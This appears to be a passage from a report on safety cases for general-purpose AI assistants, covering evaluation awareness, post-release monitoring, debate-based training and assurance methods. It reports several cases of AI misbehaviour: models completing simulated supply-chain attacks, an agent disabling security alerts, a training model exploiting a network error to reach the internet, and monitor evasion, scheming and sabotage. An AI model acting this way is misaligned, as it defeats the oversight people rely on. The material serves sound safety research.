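Researchers disagree about how much evaluation awareness matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they remark on the test. thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that evaluation awareness is much higher in Google's newest model than before, with mixed evidence about its effect. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model voiced awareness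 of being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

A developer who knew the direction of the error could add a margin of safety. Because errors occur in both directions, the developer has to measure the effect for each model and test. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations. But OpenAI says that small inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses can reveal the test, and that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

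Another approach is to change the model's internal activity. The paper on disposition drift describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activity so that it acted in tests as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Developers can also train for consistency, and Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If such training succeeded, a model's awareness of being tested would be harmless, but developers would still have to check for success with tests that the model may recognize.

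### Evidence that expires with each version

A safety record applies to a particular version of a model. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported how often three OpenAI models completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack in its simulations, planting malicious code in software that others rely on. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 percent of runs with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and GPT-5.5 in none. The institute names the models' awareness of being in a simulation as the main limitation, so the rates in real use could differ. But Astra's rate was more than four times Sol's, so Sol's rate would have been a poor predictor of Astra's.

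OpenAI, by contrast, says its own tests show that Astra is less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a different simulation, which recorded 34 serious flags for Astra across 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, although Astra searched for credentials more often. Both sets of results may be correct, because Astra could behave better in most situations and worse in the kind that the institute simulated. An average over many tasks would then hide the worse behavior.

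Updates at other companies are similarly uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model handled biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse. Emergent misalignment is one reason to expect this, because a small amount of training on one subject can change a model's behavior on others.

Clean trials of an old version therefore can't simply count toward the total for a new one. Developers could treat them as weaker evidence, but they would need to know how much behavior usually changes between versions, and these examples suggest that it can change a lot. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, a developer that wanted 7.5 billion clean trials for each version would have to start again about every two months.

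OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges part of the problem. Six days after release, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Readers should interpret that absence alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

### Monitoring after release

Once a model is in use, every message is a sample from the deployment distribution. The developer no longer has to guess what users will ask, and the model has fewer reasons to think it is being tested. Deployment also provides far more data than testing. If a perfect monitor found no failures in one day of ChatGPT's officially reported traffic, the rule of three would bound the failure rate at about 1 in 800 million messages.

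Engineers who work on automated cars use safety performance indicators for this purpose. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. Crossing the threshold shows that the claim is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt. One indicator might be the number of times per million miles that a car passes a cyclist too closely.

A developer might claim that its agent uses credentials without permission in at most 5 tasks per million. At 10 million tasks a day, the developer should see no more than about 50 cases a day, give or take 7. A day with 80 cases would be strong evidence that the claim no longer holds, perhaps because of an update or a new group of users. The developer could act before any of the 80 caused serious harm. Jones and colleagues suggest a continuous version, in which the developer tracks the highest elicitation probability in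 real traffic and forecasts how much longer the model can run at low risk.

If a monitor catches only a share d of failures, the bound weakens to 3 / (d × n), and d is hard to estimate because nobody counts the failures the monitor misses. According to Kumari, OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable them. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when testers instructed them to.

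Even without such instructions, a model can interfere with a monitor. Infobae reports that, in an internal case at OpenAI, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and turned off the security alerts. The absence of alerts after that would have looked like evidence that the agent had done nothing wrong.

Some harms also never appear in the logs. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a medicine, the conversation may end politely, and the harm happens weeks later, where the developer cannot observe it.

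### Training that continues in use

Monitoring detects a change in behavior, but the developer still has to correct it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) proposes to keep training the model while it works. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data center with no outside connection, and then sends out something like a research paper. The developers reset the data center before the next session.

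They train the agent through debate, because people may not be able to judge its work directly. In the version they have in mind, one system breaks an answer down into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. A simulated human judge settles disputes over the smallest claims, and the training rewards the systems accordingly. The hope is that a lie in a complicated answer eventually depends on a false claim simple enough for a person to judge. The safety case makes four claims:

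1. Training has brought the systems close to the best possible play, where neither could do much better by changing its approach.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share of errors below a limit, ε, during use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

The third claim removes the need for tests that represent actual use, because the agent's work becomes training material. The sketch also partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' objection to safety cases that rely on tests at release, because the sketch's main evidence comes from how the developers train the system.

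The fourth claim depends on how many errors it takes to cause harm. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every error, but argue that effective sabotage would still require several bad actions because a separate process checks the finished paper. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a session and ε is 1 in 1,000, so it makes 10 errors on average. If sabotage requires 50 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of at least 50 errors in one session is far below one in a trillion.

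The errors would not be independent if the agent coordinated them across sessions, which the sketch lists as a reason for doubt. The first claim also has a gap, because a model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

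### When one failure is too many

If a single bad action is enough for sabotage, the same agent, with 10 expected errors per session, is almost certain to commit sabotage in its first session. Reducing ε to 1 in a million lowers the chance to about 1 percent per session. At two sessions a day, the chance of at least one act of sabotage in a year would still be more than 99.9 percent.

According to Buhl and colleagues, relying on continued training requires ρ × k to be small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do and k is the number of decisions before the next correction. If an agent pays invoices of up to $500 and is corrected after every 200 payments, it can lose at most $100,000 between corrections, however badly it behaves. If the agent can delete the only copy of the company's records, one decision can ruin the company, and more frequent corrections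 won't help because the harm is complete after the first mistake.

The developer would have to check each action before the agent takes it. Buhl and colleagues consider a similar approach for high-stakes uses, in which the system would use debate to assess several candidate actions and then choose among them. They expect this to reduce the risk but not remove it. The safety case would also depend once again on whether a guard recognizes every harmful action.

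A record of past safety is especially weak evidence about catastrophes. The rule of three applies to time as well as trials, so one year without a catastrophe is consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as three a year. Lowering that bound to one every ten years would take thirty years without a catastrophe, and the developer will probably replace the model within months.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers of systems too important to fail could still monitor for early warnings and near misses, and act before a dangerous stage. For example, a developer could count how often the model fails to refuse a request for help with a weapon and a classifier then stops it. Near misses are more common than disasters, so the developer would see a trend much sooner. But the count would only help anticipate disasters that begin in the same way, and it would miss any request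 that neither the model nor the classifier recognizes as dangerous.

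## A safety case that claims no complete data

A check on payments can stop an agent from paying a stranger, and trials without failures can put an upper bound on how often it makes a common mistake, but neither would stop someone from collecting the steps for a weapon over ten harmless-looking conversations. The developer of a general-purpose assistant therefore has to combine boundaries, guards and observed behavior in one safety case, using each for the claims it best supports.

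### A skeleton case for an assistant

Suppose a developer offers an assistant that answers questions and can also work as an agent, running code, searching the web and managing a user's files and email. People send it 100 million messages and 10 million agent tasks a day. The table outlines a safety case for releasing version 7.

| Part of the case | What the developer claims | Main support |
|---|---|---|
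| Top claim | Releasing version 7 for the next 90 days poses no unreasonable risk of severe harm | All the rows below |
| Context | The model runs only on the developer's servers, with listed tools and safeguards, for users with accounts | Configuration records |
| Outcome: weapons | Nobody gets help that makes a mass-casualty attack significantly more likely | Refusals, classifiers and account reviews, attacked together |
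| Outcome: cyberattacks | Neither the agent nor a user with its help breaks into critical systems | Network limits, classifiers, an inability argument for the hardest targets |
| Outcome: lost data | The agent cannot permanently delete a user's files | Code that keeps deleted files for 30 days |
| Outcome: subversion | The model does not covertly work against its developer | Training records, audits, logs of internal use |
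| List of outcomes | No other severe outcome is likely enough to matter | Outside reviewers, incident reports |
| Behavior | The agent uses credentials without permission in at most 5 tasks per million | Trials sampled from real use |
| Monitoring | The developer would notice within a day if that rate doubled | Daily counts of flagged tasks |
| Withdrawal | The developer can return every user to version 6 within an hour | Rehearsals |

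The context describes the system, whereas in a driving case it mostly describes the world. It lists no subjects or tasks, because users choose those. The developer can check every entry and will know when one changes, for instance when the agent gets a new tool. The context can also exclude some uses, such as drafting discharge summaries, for which a hospital would need its own case.

Each outcome needs different support. Deleting a file is a single action that code can intercept, so the claim about lost data holds whatever the user types. Helping with weapons involves no such action, and the model can probably provide too much relevant information for the developer to argue that it is unable to help. The developer therefore relies on several safeguards and has testers attack them together, in case one trick defeats them all.

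By the rule of three, the behavior claim needs 600,000 trials without a failure. If the model recognizes 43 percent of them as tests and the developer conservatively discards those, the number rises to about 1.05 million. At ten minutes per task, a thousand agents working in parallel would finish in about a week. That is practical for a claim about credentials. A similar claim about weapons would be useless, because 5 failures per million messages would mean 500 a day.

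The monitoring claim depends on simple counts. If roughly 50 cases are expected each day, a monitor that catches half of them would flag about 25, give or take 5, and about 50 if the rate doubled. The safety case includes this claim because, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out, "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

Withdrawing a faulty update limits the damage but does not undo it. Suppose an update raises the rate to 100 per million, or about 42 cases an hour. If the developer takes six hours to notice and one more to switch back, about 290 cases will have happened. That may be tolerable if each is an agent reading a folder without asking permission, but not if each is the loss of somebody's only copy of a file, so the developer relies on code to prevent such losses.

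### Where a driving case would cite its data

In a safety case for a driving system, engineers work down from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, to requirements for the detector and then for its training images. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* includes this chain in its argument for single-purpose models and has developers justify both the training and the test data.

The assistant's developer cannot finish that chain because it has no declared conditions to compare the data with. To support the outcome claims, the developer cites guards and the results of attacks on them, instead of the training images a driving case would cite. To support the behavior claim, it cites a random sample of real use, where a driving case would cite a test set that covers the operating domain.

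Data still matters in the assistant's safety case, but mostly because of what the developer has removed. Feakins and colleagues trace a model's ability to help with weapons to the dangerous material in its pretraining text. They suggest changing pretraining to limit this ability, but say the corpus is too large to eliminate it completely. Claiming to have removed every dangerous passage would be about as hard to defend as claiming to have included every road condition. The developer can defend the claim that filtering reduced the material, but has to test the finished model to measure how much dangerous knowledge remains.

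| | Driving case | Assistant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Declared roads, weather, speeds and times | Model version, tools, safeguards, users |
| Role of data | Partly replaces a specification, so it must cover the declared conditions | Removal of dangerous material, search for known gaps |
| Main evidence | Dataset checks, scenario tests, test miles, fleet records | Tests of guards, attacks on all safeguards together, sampled behavior, monitoring |
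| What invalidates the case | A relevant condition that the data lacks, a car outside its domain, more incidents than predicted | An unlisted severe outcome, a trick that defeats every safeguard, a new dangerous ability, more incidents than predicted |
| When to redo it | New software, a larger domain, new kinds of road user | Every new version or tool, and every 90 days |

The list of outcomes is the nearest thing to a completeness claim in the assistant's case, and no reviewer can prove it complete.

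### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby published in 2021, gives doubts a formal place in a safety case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies it to decisions about deploying AI. In the positive view, the developer builds the argument and checks that the conclusion follows from the evidence. In the negative view, reviewers then look for doubts, called defeaters. They can refute a defeater, or the developer can change the system so that the defeater no longer applies. Finally, in the view of residual risk, somebody has to judge whether the remaining doubts are tolerable.

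For the assistant, the list might begin like this:

- An update changes the model's behavior. The case covers only version 7, so this doubt doesn't affect it, but the developer needs a new case for version 8.
- The model behaves better when it recognizes a test. The developer can discount the trials and compare them with logs of real use. What remains is probably tolerable for misused credentials, because monitoring would reveal a higher rate. It is harder to accept for subversion, since a model that hides its intentions in tests may also hide them in use.
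- The monitor never recognizes some kind of failure. Staff can plant simulated incidents and count how many it catches, but only of kinds they have thought of.
- Somebody steals the model and uses it without the safeguards. The weapons claim therefore also depends on evidence about security.
- The list of outcomes lacks a severe one. Nobody can refute this. A developer could start with a small release, so that an unforeseen harm would be smaller and easier to stop.

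Whether a remaining doubt is tolerable depends on how bad the harm would be if the doubt were justified, how soon anybody would notice the harm, and whether they could undo it. The same doubt can therefore be acceptable for one claim but not for another.

This kind of safety case suits a claim that can never be complete, because the developer has to show who looked for problems, what they found and how the developer responded, but not that nothing has been left out. When someone discovers a new kind of failure after release, it becomes another defeater, and the developer revises the case or withdraws the model.

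However, the method cannot solve the open-world problem. Its goal is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no further information should overturn the conclusion. This requires claiming that every doubt that could overturn it has been found. Engineers might be able to justify that claim for a simple emergency brake. For a general-purpose assistant, the most a developer can honestly report is that capable people with enough time and access found no doubt that they considered intolerable. This weaker claim can still be good evidence if those people had reason to look hard.

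Barrett and colleagues also look for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that aren't strictly true but are true enough for the purpose. One is the rule of three's assumption that trials are independent, which may be close enough to true when strangers ask an agent to sort their email.

They also worry that companies now prepare safety cases under time pressure and with AI help, so a document can look coherent although nobody fully understands it. They want the person who approves a release to be able to explain, challenge and revise the case, and to write down any gaps in their own understanding and whether those gaps matter. They have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

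### The dispute over frontier safety cases

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier model researchers have adopted the safety case from older industries but not the method behind it, so a failure to find problems becomes the reason for release. The decisions that shaped the model, such as how to filter the pretraining text or whether to adopt a design that makes its reasoning harder to read, receive little attention.

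Feakins and colleagues also have narrower complaints. The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues directly supports its claim that a model poses no risk of novel attacks with evidence, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote one of the founding papers in 2024, suggested turning safety arguments into hard standards, although safety cases are supposed to change with the system. They also considered only catastrophes, defined as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level.

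The top goal in their own case study is that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Under this goal, they consider two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals. The other is the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, they base their argument on controls during development, at deployment and after release, and support each control with data or published results.

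A simpler example in the same paper shows how a developer could handle the remaining risk. Some dangerous knowledge will survive in the pretraining text, so the developer trains the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. That person may also have to accept a side effect of training on human feedback, which can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

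For deceptive behavior, Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception. Deliberative alignment reduced scheming, meaning covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Feakins and colleagues say a developer could treat the remaining scheming as residual risk. But that rate comes from tests designed to provoke scheming, so the person accepting the risk can't learn from it how often scheming would happen in use.

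They also see a problem in the usual definition of risk as probability combined with severity. If a release could cause human extinction, the severity seems infinite, and so does the risk, however unlikely the event. They propose the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer can stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the harm really is infinite, no effort is disproportionate, so the principle can be applied only after somebody assigns the harm a finite value.

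The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticize have some good replies. Clymer and colleagues deliberately covered only decisions about deployment during a limited period, and said that others could adapt their framework to decisions about continuing training. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and others acknowledged that it was still unclear what such cases would look like, and briefly discussed steps throughout a system's life. Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) included development steps and asked whether current training encourages deception. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge all this, but find the treatment too thin.

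A stronger reply concerns Feakins and colleagues' comparison with aircraft engines, whose safety comes mainly from careful design. An engineer can calculate from a fan blade's shape much of what it will do when a bird hits it, but an AI developer can't calculate from training decisions how a model will behave. Few developers would have predicted emergent misalignment, for example. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an engine, and the safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished model.

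But a development record can reveal problems that tests would miss. If it shows that some training tasks rewarded the model for cheating, reviewers have reason for doubt even if the finished model passes every test. Both sides would therefore do better to treat development history mainly as a source of defeaters.

Hilton and colleagues also propose a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining. Feakins and colleagues object that this divides a process whose steps affect one another, but separate cases still give someone a chance to refuse approval before the company spends money on the next stage.

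### Joining the model's case to the product's

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, whose first author, Habli, is also one of the critics, tries to join the two kinds of case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The structure has four modules:

- An ethical argument at the top that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed.
- An argument for each system in its setting, for example that a hospital's assistant is safe throughout its working life, both inside its declared conditions and outside them.
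- An argument for a model trained for one purpose, which is where the dataset evidence belongs.
- An argument for a general-purpose model, whose top claim is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes".

A system's safety case can rest on a general-purpose model argument, a purpose-specific one, or a purpose-specific argument built on a general-purpose one. For example, a hospital that lets a general-purpose model search its own records would justify this in the purpose-specific module.

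The general-purpose module adapts the framework by Clymer and colleagues. For each dangerous capability, a developer argues either that the model cannot cause the unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it sounds, because the York researchers accept the structure they criticize as one module and object only to treating it as the whole case.

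An example from intensive care shows what the modules are meant to add. A system learned from patient records how to dose vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden large changes of dose are dangerous, and the system recommended them in 35 percent of cases, while doctors made them in 3 percent. The researchers turned this known hazard into a training requirement by adding a penalty for such changes to the training objective. They also adjusted the system's inputs, and together these changes reduced the figure to 8 percent. Nobody can do this for every use of a general-purpose model before release, but a company that builds a medical product on one can do it for the hazards it knows about.

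The ethical module also includes a claim that a developer might otherwise not examine, which is that no group bears risk without getting any benefit. The possible victims of an attack planned with the assistant's help may never have used it, so a survey of satisfied customers would not show that those victims accept the risk.

The BIG Argument shows where each argument belongs, but it doesn't make any of them easier to support, and its general-purpose module still needs a list of dangerous capabilities. The BIG Argument acknowledges that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has not had independent scrutiny, and that critics of safety cases in general point to a lack of robust evidence that they work.

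Connecting the modules also depends on the model's developer sharing its argument. Barrett and colleagues use the example of an invented company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write some of its product code. RobotCorp has to consider whether the agent might scheme, for instance by deliberately planting a flaw. It would benefit from a component safety case, an argument about the model alone that RobotCorp could include in its own safety case. Barrett and colleagues conclude that frontier developers do not currently make component safety cases available to customers. They could work through the example because Google DeepMind had published a case in 2025 that could serve as a component safety case.

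RobotCorp also shows why a customer can't simply copy a developer's claims about withdrawal. Barrett and colleagues raise three timing problems with the claim that someone would take down a misbehaving agent. People need time to respond after they detect a problem, the model may become more capable while the claim is in force, and some of the code will already be in products that customers have bought. Switching off the agent would not remove a planted flaw from a robot already on a factory floor.

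A useful component case would state the model version, the claims and their limits, and the unresolved defeaters. The defeaters would be the most useful part to both RobotCorp and an attacker, so developers have a legitimate reason not to publish them. Developers could instead share them confidentially with customers who build safety-critical products.

### Safety cases in practice

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues for requiring structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. This partly answers Feakins and colleagues, because it moves the safety argument from the release decision back into training.

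*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes the procedure. The safety case has to cover training in conduct, containment and monitoring. Another member of the team then writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, the company prepares to pause every affected run at once.

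The dissenting report resembles Assurance 2.0's search for defeaters, though its author works for the company that wants to continue the run. The rule about new problems had a precedent a week earlier. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that on September 20, a model in training used a network configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

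By November the requirement had spread beyond training runs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that OpenAI's researchers must link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. A central system called Control Room checks whether each job still has permission to run, and if Control Room fails, no job can run. Once somebody decides to stop a job, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. In the skeleton case's faulty update, 35 seconds would allow less than one additional incident, and nearly all the harm would come from the hours before anybody noticed.

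Control Room can confirm that somebody approved a safety case, but not that the case is good. The BIG Argument cites the review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how safety cases can become mere paperwork. A company that needs an approved case for every research job will be tempted to reuse the last one with small changes. The dissenting report and the vetoes are useful only if people sometimes use them to stop a run.

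Outsiders will soon be able to check some of the claims. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research and METR, and with Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work and behave. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

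- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its safeguards.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behavior.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These could serve almost unchanged as the subclaims under "subversion" in the skeleton case. The last one matters most, because the evidence for the claims about tests and internal use is weak if an attempt at subversion would probably go unnoticed.

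Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

The safety cases themselves are less open. Under the guidelines that 卜 describes, internal oversight bodies and auditors can see them, while the duty to inform the public concerns investigations of serious incidents. Developers have published some partial examples, including Google DeepMind's case and a set of sketches from Anthropic. A shared format might encourage them to publish more. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards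 body by early 2027.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed that companies show again that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can monitor the model, which OpenAI has found becomes harder as models improve. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

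OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. It would also miss gains from tools, such as those GPT-5.4 made on the Brainfuck problems, so the other evaluations would have to measure them.
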